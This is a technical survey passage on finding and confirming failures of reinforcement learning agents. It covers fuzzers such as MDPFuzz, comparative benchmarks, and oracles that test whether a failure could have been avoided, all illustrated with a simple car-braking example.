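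Betten and colleagues run several trained policies from each candidate state so that the result doesn't depend on one agent. They score a state by the share of policies that fail there, but give it zero if all of them fail, so the highest possible score with five policies is 4/5. The score measures how hard the whole run is, not how much the next decision matters, so it can pick out a state such as (8,0), where the fatal mistake comes two steps later. A state where all five policies fail scores zero even if another policy could survive it, the same as a state that no policy could survive.

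## Searching for failing states by mutation

A tester who has only a simulator and a trained agent can search for failures by trial and error. The tester keeps a pool of starting states, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the agent from the result. If the agent crashes, the tester records a failure. If it passes but comes closer to failing than before, or behaves in a new way, the tester adds the changed state to the pool and may change it again later. Software testers call this *fuzzing* and each change a *mutation*. Each episode starts from the test state, so the agent controls the whole run.

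In the small car example, the agent brakes when the distance is 4 or less and otherwise accelerates. Suppose the pool holds only the normal start, (10,0), and each mutation changes the distance or the speed by one. The only two possible mutations are (9,0), from which the agent passes, and (10,1), from which it crashes. The fuzzer therefore soon finds a bug that normal runs would never reveal. Whether it finds more depends on whether it keeps (9,0) in the pool.

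### How MDPFuzz works

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced a fuzzer that observes the states and the total reward of each run but needs no access to the agent's network or to the transition probabilities. It works in six steps:

1. Fill the pool with random starting states.
2. Estimate the sensitivity of each one, meaning how much the total reward changes when the start changes slightly.
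3. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and mutate it.
4. Run the agent from the mutated state and record the total reward and the sequence of states.
5. If the agent crashes, save the starting state as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if the sequence of states is new.
6. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

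To estimate the sensitivity of a state s, the fuzzer runs the agent from s and from a copy with a small random change Δs. If the two runs earn rewards r and r′, then

sensitivity(s) = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

where ‖Δs‖ is the size of the change. Suppose the car earns one point per metre and loses 25 for a crash. The run from (10,0) earns 9 points, while the run from (10,1) earns 10 − 25 = −15. The sensitivity of (10,0) is therefore 24 if the random change raises the speed. If it reduces the distance instead, the sensitivity is 0, because the run from (9,0) also earns 9 points. A single random change gives only a rough estimate.

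To decide whether a sequence of states is new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover that part of the space of possible sequences:

p(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₀) · [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] · … · [p(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) / p(sₙ₋₁)]

This formula relies on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, so the fuzzer needs just two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each is a Gaussian mixture model, which approximates a distribution by adding up several bell curves. A low density means the sequence is unlike earlier ones. In one illustration, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer adds its initial state to the pool. After the fuzzer updates the model, the sequence's density rises to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as new. Checking a sequence this way took 0.25 seconds in one case, compared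 with 54 seconds for measuring the distance to 1,000 stored sequences.

The car example shows how this second rule could help. The run from (9,0) earns no less than the run from (10,0), so a fuzzer guided only by reward would discard it. Its pool would never grow, and (10,1) would be the only bug it found. A fuzzer that also looks for new sequences could keep (9,0), and one more mutation would take it to (8,0), another bug. Pang and colleagues saw something similar with a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Guided only by reward, the fuzzer found almost no new crashes after four hours and soon ran out of states to mutate. With both rules, it found 37 more in the next eight hours.

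In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in each of five systems, including self-driving cars and a walking robot. These figures had no random-testing baseline, so they don't show how much the guidance contributed.

### A replication without the novelty model

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reimplemented MDPFuzz and compared it with random testing and with a simpler fuzzer that keeps the sensitivity estimate and the reward rule but ignores novelty. They used the four original test environments and three new ones. The simpler fuzzer did better in most cases. They also varied the three settings of the novelty model, in case the original values were poor, and still concluded that the model does not help find more faults.

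One likely reason is computation time. For a run of 100 steps, the model has to evaluate about 200 densities, and the simpler fuzzer can run more tests in that time.

Problems in the original code may explain part of the disagreement. The code included the simpler fuzzer only for the walking robot, and that version was slowed down by computing densities it didn't use. In a game where several agents must avoid each other, a programming error filled the pool with the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states. About 20% of the mutations for the walking robot changed nothing.

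The replication confirms that MDPFuzz finds failures, but it removes most of the support for this novelty model. A measure of novelty that is better or takes less compute might still be useful.

### Searching over whole episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes STARLA, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm to search over whole episodes. The algorithm repeatedly selects and varies the most promising episodes in a population, where each episode is a sequence of states and actions. A machine-learning model predicts which episodes contain a violation and steers the search towards them. The tester needs the agent's training data but not access to its internals.

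To make the prediction easier, STARLA groups states that the agent rates alike. It divides the agent's value estimate for each action by a number d and rounds up. Two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action. With d = 5, estimates of 12 and 14 both give 3, while 16 gives 4. Because the groups depend on the agent's own estimates, a dangerous state can be grouped with a harmless one if the agent hasn't learned the difference.

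The paper argues against testing agents with adversarial attacks, which tamper with states or actions during a run. Such attacks often produce unrealistic states, and they test how well the agent withstands interference rather than whether its policy obeys the safety rule. This objection applies less to MDPFuzz, which changes only the initial state. Pang and colleagues left later states unchanged because of a similar concern, that altering the scene mid-run could make it incoherent.

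They also measured how much tampering a good driving agent can tolerate. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 frames each, they forced the steering fully to one side in a single frame, and no run ended in a collision. When they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of the runs ended in one. Such a collision would provide little evidence about the policy, since the tester would have made half of the steering decisions.

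STARLA's definitions rule out such cases. An episode is valid if every state in it is reachable from the initial state, and a valid episode is also executable if the agent would choose every action in it. A violation in an executable episode is therefore something the agent would do, but neither condition requires that another policy could have avoided it.

According to the paper, a low reward is also an unreliable sign of a violation, since a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more. With the same number of episodes, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and rocking an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar).

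### Five methods and random testing compared

Papers on fuzzing have used different agents, settings and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore ran random testing and five other methods under the same conditions:

- MDPFuzz, in an updated version that takes the replication into account.
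- CureFuzz, which judges novelty by how badly a neural network predicts the output of another network.
- G-Model, which uses a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, to produce unusual starting states.
- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.
- QDFuzz, which looks for failures that differ from each other in behaviour.

The test problems were MountainCar, a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker) and a city driving simulator (CARLA). The agents failed from 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random starts respectively. Each method had 12 hours per problem, and the team repeated every experiment five times. The table shows the average number of crashes and, for the two harder problems, the number of groups a clustering program sorted the crashes into, based on the agent's behaviour.

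| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | BipedalWalker groups | CARLA groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

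MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every problem, but random testing was second on the two simpler ones. Random testing has no overhead, so it ran about 627,000 tests on MountainCar, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz and fewer than 90,000 for CureFuzz. The order changes if the number of tests is limited, as on a real robot. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests found a crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing.

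The CARLA results are less certain. Over only five runs, the number of crashes MDPFuzz found there had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

No method found both the most crashes and the most varied ones. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing, but they fell into only two groups. Two is probably the minimum, because the score used to choose the number of groups is only defined for two or more. The methods also started from the same seeds but rarely found crashes from the same ones, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast method with one that searches for variety.

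Some of the differences reflect how a method manages its pool. CureFuzz was given 1,000 starting states on BipedalWalker and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repetition. It also discards states from its pool aggressively and stopped well before the 12 hours were over, so its total probably depends more on how it discards states than on how often the agent fails.

The team also trained the BipedalWalker agent further on the crashes from each method. After the agent trained on QDFuzz's crashes, a second QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer crashes. But on 1,000 held-out random starts, the failure rate rose slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9%, and the agent had previously passed most of the starts it now failed (1.5 of the 1.9 percentage points). The training seems to have shifted failures to other starts more than it reduced them. After the agent trained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48%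 more crashes than before. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, even though SeqDivFuzz had supplied the fewest crashes.

### A second policy as a check on validity

Kang and colleagues count a crash only if another policy, trained independently, completes the task from the same start. For each problem, they chose the policy that failed least often in random testing. These validation policies had failure rates of 0% on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% on CARLA. The check is much simpler than a formal proof that the failure was avoidable, and it works in environments that are too large for such a proof.

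Validation can discard real bugs, because a crash doesn't count if the validation policy also fails, even if a third policy could have passed. This matters most when the tested agent and the validation policy share a weakness, for instance because both trained on the same kind of road. In deterministic environments, the count after validation is therefore conservative.

Chance can make it too high. Suppose two equally good driving policies each have a 7% chance of crashing from every start, through bad luck alone. In 0.07 × 0.93, or 6.5%, of the tests, the first policy would crash and the second wouldn't, and the check would count the crash as the first policy's fault. This could affect tests in CARLA, because Mazouni and Gotlieb report that they know of no way to control all of its randomness, such as which way other cars turn at a junction. Running both policies several times from each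 start would show whether one is safer there.

### Choosing tests when reward gives no direction

Reward-guided fuzzers rely on differences in reward to identify which passing runs came close to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this signal weakens as agents improve. In Cart Pole, every passing run earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't show how close the pole came to falling. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, some safe starting states lead to low rewards, which can draw the search away from real failures.

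Priority Random Testing begins with the tester's judgement of which initial states are hardest, such as a high speed for a lander. To cover the rest of the space, it places each new test far from the earlier ones. It doesn't use rewards or the locations of failures already found, and it doesn't run the agent while choosing tests.

The method places each new test as far as it can from the earlier ones, with some randomness added. If one input ranges from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, then without the randomness the next test goes to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest test, so the test after that goes there. With several inputs, the method fills the gaps one input at a time. It favours extreme values, which suits tasks where the extremes are hardest. In MountainCar, the hardest case is a car at rest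 in the valley, so the tester folds the range to make the method favour the middle.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on agents that failed from fewer than 0.3% of random starts. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. Humanoid is a simulated robot that has to walk without falling.

| Problem | Failures per 100,000 random starts | Priority Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
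|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| MountainCar | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

Priority Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Its advantage on Humanoid was probably smaller than measured. At a failure rate of 112 in 100,000, random testing needs about 893 tests on average to find a failure, so the random testing runs in this experiment were somewhat unlucky. Compared with 893 tests, the saving would be 41%.

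MDPFuzz did best on MountainCar, where low rewards surround the failures and guide the search towards them. The failures there were also slightly to one side of where the tester had predicted. However, MDPFuzz began with 2,000 passing runs in its pool, which the count of 96 apparently excludes. On Humanoid, its novelty model would have needed about 553 seconds per test, so the team switched it off.

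These results are consistent with the benchmark in which MDPFuzz found the most crashes. That benchmark counted total crashes, which favors a method that keeps testing around a weak spot. Counting the tests before the first failure instead favors finding any weak spot quickly. This second measure is often more useful for an agent that rarely fails, since one confirmed failure is enough to show that the agent has a fault.

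The team also looked at where agents failed in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar, using agents trained with eight methods. Whatever the training method, many failures formed solid blocks in regions where the tester would expect them. Others were isolated points elsewhere, which only an even spread of tests is likely to find.

### Test suites for more than one agent

If different agents tend to fail in the same places, a tester can reuse tests. Betten and colleagues build test suites for this purpose. They select test states by the difficulty score from the last section, which is the share of several trained policies that fail, or zero if none of them passes. To vary the behaviour the cases produce, they divide the candidates into a grid and keep only the hardest case in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies' runs differ from each other, and the other measures how confident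 the policies are about their first action. The candidates can come from any testing method, including MDPFuzz.

They tested this on simplified versions of four Atari games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They ran MDPFuzz against the best policy for each game and collected at least 20,000 of its failures. They then checked how many of these failures another policy could avoid, and how often 20 other strong policies failed the tests confirmed as solvable.

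| Game | Failures confirmed as solvable | Average failure rate of other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% |

In Breakout, the original policy failed all of these tests, but the others failed fewer than a quarter of them. A new agent's low failure rate on such a suite may therefore only mean that it has different weaknesses. Comparing it with the original agent on these tests would be unfair to the original, because the fuzzer chose tests that made the original fail.

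Using 15 policies to select the cases from the same candidates raised the failure rates of the 20 other policies by about 5 to 17 percentage points. Each added policy made the suites harder, but by less than the one before, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of policies.

Choosing the hardest cases without the grid produced suites with little variety. In Asterix, the policies failed 95% of these tests, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. In Space Invaders, each test led to about 2 different observations on average, compared with about 31 for the suite that used the grid.

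A reusable suite favours mistakes that many policies make, so it can miss a fault that only the agent under test has. The tester can use the suite for a first comparison and then run a search aimed at the chosen agent.

### What each method assumes about its test states

A mutated state can be impossible to survive, impossible to reach, or unlike anything the agent would encounter in deployment. The methods handle these problems differently.

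| Method | Reason to think the test can be passed | Reason to think the situation can arise |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | An argument from the rules of each environment | Small changes to starting states, with checks by some simulators |
| STARLA | None required by its definition of a fault | Every state must be reachable, and every action must be the agent's own |
| Benchmark by Kang and colleagues | A second policy passes | Starting states within set limits |
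| Priority Random Testing | The hardest starts are solvable | Starting states within limits set by the tester |
| Reusable suites | At least one of several policies passes | Every value in the game state stays within its limits |

Whether a better policy could have avoided a failure found by MDPFuzz depends on the environment. In CARLA, the agent's car begins at a standstill and the simulator stops other vehicles from causing crashes, so a car that stays put avoids every collision. For the walking robot, Pang and colleagues put flat ground between obstacles so that a good policy could get past them. In other environments, some failures may be unavoidable. In the Atari experiment, 11% to 62% of the failures from MDPFuzz had no confirmed solution. A better policy might solve some of these, but Betten and colleagues suspect that many are unsolvable.

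Priority Random Testing relies on the assumption that if the hardest starts are solvable, so are the rest. This is plausible for a lander with two inputs. Humanoid has 47 inputs, and if the hardest starts combine extreme values of all of them, there are 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) combinations. That is too many to check, so it is less certain that every Humanoid start is solvable.

Limiting each value separately doesn't guarantee that a combination is reachable. In the car example, a distance of 10 and a speed of 1 are both normal, but a car that starts in (10,0) can never reach (10,1), the first bug the fuzzer found.

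### Failures that a crash count overstates

Repeated versions of the same failure can greatly inflate the count. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the start or the path differs at all, so when a position can vary by a tiny fraction, almost every crash is unique. On BipedalWalker, the 11,945 crashes that MDPFuzz found formed about 13 groups. The grouping is approximate, but in the examples the team inspected, it separated robots that fell forwards from robots that fell backwards.

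The word "crash" can also cover failures that harm no one. On MountainCar, it means the car didn't reach the top of the hill within 200 steps, and on CARLA it includes cars that don't reach their destination in time. A tester who wants to judge safety should count collisions separately, or a slow, careful driver may look more dangerous than a fast one that occasionally hits something.

Unavoidable crashes and multiple crashes from the same fault also inflate the count. A fuzzer that tried all 44 states of the car example would report 11 crashes. But if the car always starts in (10,0), only one fault, accelerating in (5,2), could cause a crash, and only after a disturbance.

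## Checking that a failed test could have been passed

A high failure rate can mean that the agent is bad or that the tests were impossible to pass, and the failure count alone doesn't show which. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural-network policies on ten planning tasks, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. In a task called Spanner, the agent failed to reach the goal from about 98% of the test states, and none of these failures was avoidable. In six other tasks, every failure was avoidable.

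Steinmetz and colleagues call this problem *bug confirmation*, which means deciding whether another policy would have done better from a state where the agent did badly. To decide this exactly, the tester needs the best achievable safety B(s), which in general requires finding an optimal solution from that state. This is infeasible for most tasks that developers train agents to do, so practical test oracles confirm some bugs and leave other failures undecided.

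### What bounds can prove

Let Bπ(s) be the probability that the policy under test stays safe from state s. The state is a bug if B(s) > Bπ(s). The tester can estimate Bπ(s) by running the agent, but often has only a lower and an upper bound on B(s):

L(s) ≤ B(s) ≤ U(s)

The lower bound confirms a bug if it is higher than the agent's own result:

if L(s) > Bπ(s), then B(s) > Bπ(s)

The upper bound U(s) can't confirm a bug. If the agent survives 60% of runs and U(s) is 90%, the best policy might survive 90% of runs or do no better than the agent. Steinmetz and colleagues proved a general form of this result that also covers costs and rewards. Bounds confirm a bug only when they come with a solution better than the agent's.

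An upper bound can still show that the agent isn't at fault. If U(s) is no higher than Bπ(s), no policy does better from state s, so failures there don't count against the agent.

Comparing two states does not get around this result. Suppose an agent survives 90% of runs from one state and 50% from another, a drop of 40 percentage points. If the best policy's survival rate drops by less than that, the agent must be doing worse than necessary in the second state. But if the tester's upper bound on the best policy's survival rate is 100% for the first state, the tester can only show a smaller drop with a lower bound above 60% for the second. That lower bound already exceeds the agent's 50%, so it confirms the bug without the comparison. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that this holds for any two states and any such bounds.

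A reference trajectory can provide the lower bound L(s). On the dry road, replaying its remaining actions always avoids a crash, so L(s) is 1 for every state on the trajectory and any failure there is a bug. On ice, replaying the recorded actions from (4,3) gives a lower bound of only 0.34. This is enough to confirm a bug in an agent that survives 20% of runs from there, but not in one that survives 40%, even though the best policy survives 45%.

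Although the trajectory gives bounds only for the states on it, it can shorten the search for a bound at other states. The example agent, which brakes when the distance is 4 or less and otherwise accelerates, crashes from (5,2). This state is not on the fast trajectory, but braking and then accelerating takes the car through (4,1) to (2,2), which is on it. From there, the recorded actions bring the car safely to a stop, so the tester only has to find two actions to prove that the crash was avoidable.

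### Searching for a better run

One oracle that Steinmetz and colleagues tested is a short *lookahead*. It tries every sequence of d actions from the failed state and lets the agent choose the actions after that, so the search can be short. If any of these runs does better than the agent's original run, the state is a bug.

For the car, the oracle can confirm six of the example agent's seven bugs with a single action. From (5,2), for instance, the oracle brakes once, and the agent then stops the car by itself. The exception is (8,0), where coasting or braking leaves the car in place and accelerating takes it to (7,1), from which the agent also crashes. With two actions, the oracle can accelerate and then brake, which takes the car to (7,0). The agent stops safely from there, so a lookahead of two confirms all seven bugs.

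In the planning experiments, Steinmetz and colleagues also used a lookahead depth of two, because the agent typically took at least 0.2 seconds to compute each decision. In the six tasks where every failure was avoidable, the share of failures that the lookahead confirmed as avoidable ranged from 98% in Transport to 20% in VisitAll. A tester who treated unconfirmed failures as unavoidable would have been wrong about four out of five of the VisitAll agent's failures.

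Every failure in these six tasks was avoidable because the agent could undo the harmful effects of any action, so it could never get stuck. When the rules of a task guarantee a solution, the tester doesn't need to search for one.

Other oracles try to improve the agent's own plan. Steinmetz and colleagues gave successful plans to Aras, an existing program that looks for versions requiring less effort. In Blocksworld, Aras improved the plan for 20% of the states the agent had solved, compared with 49% for the lookahead, but it found more improvements than the lookahead in several other tasks. These tests measured wasted effort, so a safety tester would need a program that looks for plans without a violation.

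### Comparing with a harder state

Software testers often don't know the correct output of a program, but do know how two outputs should relate. For example, a search for flights under £100 should never return more results than one for flights under £200. Checking such a relation is called *metamorphic testing*. Eniser and colleagues apply the idea to agents by comparing a state with one that is easier by construction. If the agent does worse in the easier state, it has a bug in that state.

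A state t is easier than s, in their sense, if any policy for s can be adapted to do at least as well from t. The best achievable safety of t is then at least that of s. If the agent does better in s than in t,

B(t) ≥ B(s) ≥ Bπ(s) > Bπ(t)

so some policy does better than the agent from t. This is consistent with the result about bounds. Knowing that t is easier turns the agent's own success in s into a lower bound for t.

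At the same speed, a test is always easier when the car starts farther from the wall, because any actions that stop the car in time from 4 metres also stop it in time from 5. To check a failure, the tester moves the car 1 metre closer to the wall and runs the agent again.

| State where the agent crashed | Harder state | Result in the harder state | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | (4,2) | Stops safely | Bug in (5,2) |
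| (8,0) | (7,0) | Stops safely | Bug in (8,0) |
| (2,3) | (1,3) | Crashes | Undecided |

The test confirms all seven of the agent's bugs without a model of the environment or a search for another policy. It correctly leaves the unrecoverable state (2,3) undecided, because the agent can't succeed in any harder version of it.

The method depends on the agent being good enough to pass the harder test. An agent that always accelerates will crash from all 40 recoverable states, but it never passes a harder test, so this oracle confirms no bugs. The lookahead has the same problem, because the car crashes soon after control returns to the agent. Both oracles suit agents that are mostly competent, and the number of confirmed bugs is not a sound way to compare a good agent with a bad one.

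Eniser and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated tasks. They made states easier by removing a car from a motorway, lowering the ground beneath a landing spacecraft, or smoothing the terrain in front of a walking robot. They kept the changes small because an agent that fails one test will probably also fail a much harder one.

The motorway task was small enough to compute the exact answer. In 24 hours, the oracle reported an average of 553 bugs, compared with 589 for a perfect oracle run on the same kind of test states. In the landing task, a separate search found that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so a plain failure count would have been at least twice the number of bugs.

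Some of the 553 reports may be due to chance. The oracle estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and compared each test state with up to 500 harder ones. If the agent's true failure rate were 10% in all of these states, the comparison should find no difference between them. But each harder state would still have a 0.5% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs. Over 500 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 92%, and the oracle would then usually report a bug that it had not established. Running the agent again from the test state and the harder state would expose most of these false alarms.

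Eniser and colleagues used a stricter rule in 2025, when they extended the method from safety to total reward. They ran the agent N times from each state and reported a bug only if the agent earned less reward from the easier state in every pair of runs. If the agent did equally well from both states, the chance of a false alarm from one comparison would be at most 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten pairs. They also used the reported states as starting points during training, which clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks, slightly reduced it in two others, and had mixed results in the remaining two.

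In these experiments, people decided which changes make a state easier. For planning tasks, a program can work this out from the task description. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) uses an oracle that stores an upper bound on the cost needed to solve each state. If state s can be solved at a cost of at most 5, and state t is at least 2 cheaper, then t can be solved at a cost of at most 3. An agent whose solution from t costs 4 therefore has a bug there.

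### From an unsafe run to a fault

Jain and colleagues combine the search for failures, the check that they were avoidable and the diagnosis of their cause in one procedure.

The procedure begins with a *biased search* for unsafe runs. The agent chooses every action, but when an action has several possible outcomes, the search is biased toward the one that looks closest to a violation. On the icy road, for example, braking in (3,3) takes the car to (1,2) if it works and to (0,3) if it fails. One version of the search weights each outcome by e⁻ʰ, where h is its distance from a violation. Failed braking leaves the car 1 metre closer to a crash than successful braking, so this version picks it 73% of the time, whereas braking fails 30% of the time on the real road. Another version always picks the closest outcome. Both can look several steps ahead when the next outcomes seem equally dangerous.

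The test oracle then looks for a policy that is certain to stay safe when started from states in the unsafe run. Its most effective version, *TarjanSafe*, is a depth-first search that accepts an action only if every possible outcome is recoverable. If an action leads back to a state that the search is still examining, TarjanSafe provisionally treats it as safe, because looping forever breaks no safety rule. It uses Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding loops in a graph, to determine when that provisional answer is final.

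Since a policy that just parks the car would do, this question is often easier than the task the agent trained for.

The last stage finds the fault, the decision that took the agent out of the recoverable states. It works backwards through the run, which lets it reuse what it has proved about later states. From (8,0), the example agent passes through (7,1), (5,2), (2,3) and (0,2) before it crashes. The analysis first finds that (0,2) is not recoverable, which helps it show the same for (2,3). It then finds a safe policy from (5,2), so the fault is the decision to accelerate there.

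Confirming a bug requires proving only that the state is recoverable, but confirming a fault also requires proving that at least one possible outcome of the agent's action is unrecoverable. The second proof is usually harder because the search has to rule out every policy, whereas a single safe policy is enough to show that a state is recoverable.

### Limiting departures from the agent's policy

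The search can save time by considering only policies that are similar to the agent's. Jain and colleagues set a limit r on how often the alternative may depart from the agent's choices in any one run. They give each departure a cost of 1 and each violation a cost of r + 1. Reaching the goal ends the run at no further cost, and in every other state the lowest worst-case cost is

J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + maxₛ′ J(s′) ]

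where C(s, a) is 0 if a is the agent's own choice and 1 otherwise. A safe alternative exists within the limit exactly when J(s) is at most r.

With r = 1, a crash has a cost of 2. Following the agent from (5,2) leads to a crash, while braking there has a cost of 1 and the agent then stops the car without another departure. J is therefore 1, which confirms the bug. Braking at (5,2) also prevents a crash when the car starts at (8,0), because the alternative can follow the agent to (5,2) before braking. A lookahead of one action misses this solution because it can only depart from the agent's choice at the start.

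Searching within the limit is *sound*, because any safe alternative it finds shows that the bug is real. It is also *incomplete*, because a state may be recoverable only with more departures. No finite limit is enough for the agent that always accelerates. This agent would drive even a parked car into the wall, so a safe alternative has to keep overruling it forever.

The limit can cause the analysis to identify the wrong fault. Suppose an agent accelerates in (10,1) and coasts everywhere else. The car reaches (8,2) and rolls through (6,2), (4,2) and (2,2) to (0,2), where it can no longer stop. The real fault is coasting in (2,2). But with r = 1, the search finds no safe alternative from (8,2), because stopping there takes two brakings and the agent never brakes. One braking is enough in (10,1), so the limited analysis identifies the decision to accelerate there as the fault, although the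 car still had 8 metres to stop afterwards.

That result still helps repair the agent, since changing only the decision in (10,1) would prevent this crash. But it doesn't prove that the decision made the crash unavoidable, so the tester should not report the decision as a confirmed fault.

### Benchmarks and later versions

Jain and colleagues tested the procedure on 13 variants of tasks that included block stacking, sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole and driving a truck along a line. They trained several neural networks for each of the new tasks and chose the best-performing unsafe one. They ran each version of the biased search 1,000 times per task instance. The search found no unsafe runs in block stacking. In the other tasks with random outcomes, the bias clearly helped, and unlimited lookahead found the most unsafe runs but took much longer.

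The test oracle experiments covered up to 1,000 states per task instance, with each check limited to 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. TarjanSafe decided almost all of these states in a fraction of a second. By contrast, experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues took hours to produce a meaningful result, partly because the agents were slow and the experiments also tested the cost of plans.

The search did not confirm bugs faster with r set to 1 or 2, and it missed many of them. TarjanSafe often confirmed a bug quickly by finding a loop in which the agent could stay safe forever, but a limited search can't use a loop that requires a departure on every round. The limit saved time mainly when no safe alternative existed, because there were fewer policies to rule out.

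In analyses of whole runs, the limited versions reported several faults in one run much more often than TarjanSafe without a limit, the method behind the 86% success rate mentioned earlier. The example of the coasting agent suggests caution about these extra faults, because some may be decisions that could still have been corrected.

These run times come from tasks that happen to suit TarjanSafe. Schmalz and Jain showed that it can take exponentially long, because it may examine the same state once for every path that leads there. They constructed a task with d layers in which TarjanSafe follows 2ᵈ paths through 2d + 2 states. With 20 layers, that is about a million paths through 42 states.

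Their replacement, *iPI*, starts with a candidate policy and tries to prove it safe. When every action in a state has failed, iPI marks the state as not recoverable and changes the policy to avoid it. It stops when the policy is safe or it has marked the starting state. The computation grows at most in proportion to b·m·n, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions across them and b the largest number of outcomes an action can have.

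On larger versions of the 2025 benchmarks, the two methods were about equally fast, and iPI decided almost all states within a second. In a new task based on the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to keep flying past obstacles, iPI was exponentially faster at proving that states were recoverable. Schmalz and Jain also considered a third method, which works backwards from every possible violation. It has the best worst-case run time of the three, but it ran out of memory because there were too many violations to list.

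In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2025) go from finding faults to fixing them in policies made up of many decision trees instead of a neural network.

### What to conclude from the oracle's answer

A tester should keep undecided failures separate from avoidable and unavoidable ones. If an oracle finds that 60 of 100 failures were avoidable and 25 were unavoidable, and leaves 15 undecided, then between 60 and 75 were avoidable. Dropping the undecided cases would make the result look more precise than it is, and might bias it, since the hardest states to analyse are the most likely to remain undecided.

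| Result of the check | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that is certain to stay safe exists | The failure was avoidable and counts as a bug | Work backwards through the run to find the fault |
| Every policy is certain to fail | The failure was unavoidable from this state | Exclude it from the failure rate, and check earlier states if the agent got there by itself |
| No policy is certain to stay safe, but some may succeed | Undecided, because the agent may have been unlucky or may have made a mistake | Compare the agent's failure rate with the lowest achievable rate |
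| No safe alternative exists within r departures, or the lookahead finds none | Undecided, because a safe policy may lie outside the limit | Raise the limit or search without one |
| The agent also fails the harder test | Undecided | Try a slightly easier comparison or search for a safe policy |
| The check runs out of time or memory | Undecided | Try another oracle, and report the case separately if that fails too |

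## Placing the agent in a test state, running the test and counting failures

All of these checks require that the agent started in the chosen state and that the tester knows how often it fails there. To put an agent in a test state, the tester can replay recorded actions, load a saved simulator state, or let another policy act first and then hand over control.

### Replay, loading and handover

A replay repeats the recorded actions, so it reaches the recorded state only if the environment responds the same way each time. In the small car example, the fast reference trajectory accelerates three times and then brakes twice to reach (1,1). On the icy road, where braking works only 70% of the time, these five actions have three possible results.

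| Result of the replay | Probability |
|---|---|
| The car is in (1,1), as intended | 49% |
| The car is in (0,2), where it can no longer stop | 21% |
| The car has already hit the wall | 30% |

The best possible policy crashes in 9% of runs that start in (1,1). If the tester counts every replay as a test, the same policy seems to fail 55% of the time. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* discards a test case only if its replay consistently ends the episode, so this test case would stay in the suite.

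The tester can check the state after each replay and discard the runs that didn't reach the test state. Discarding them doesn't bias the result in a Markov decision process, because what happens next depends only on the current state. It does require more runs, since if each of 20 replayed steps has a 95% chance of going as recorded, only 36% of replays reach the test state.

The check also requires access to the state, which the 2022 method otherwise doesn't need. A tester without that access can replay the rest of the recording several times and see how often it still succeeds. Similarly, in the paper's performance tests, the team ran the agent ten times from each point where it took over, replayed the rest of the recording ten times from the same point, and compared the average rewards.

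Loading a state avoids this drift, but few simulators have a function for it. Gross and colleagues instead intercept the function that starts a new episode, which their tool requires every simulator to have. The tester's code runs at that point and can, for example, set a spaceship's altitude and fuel before the agent's first action.

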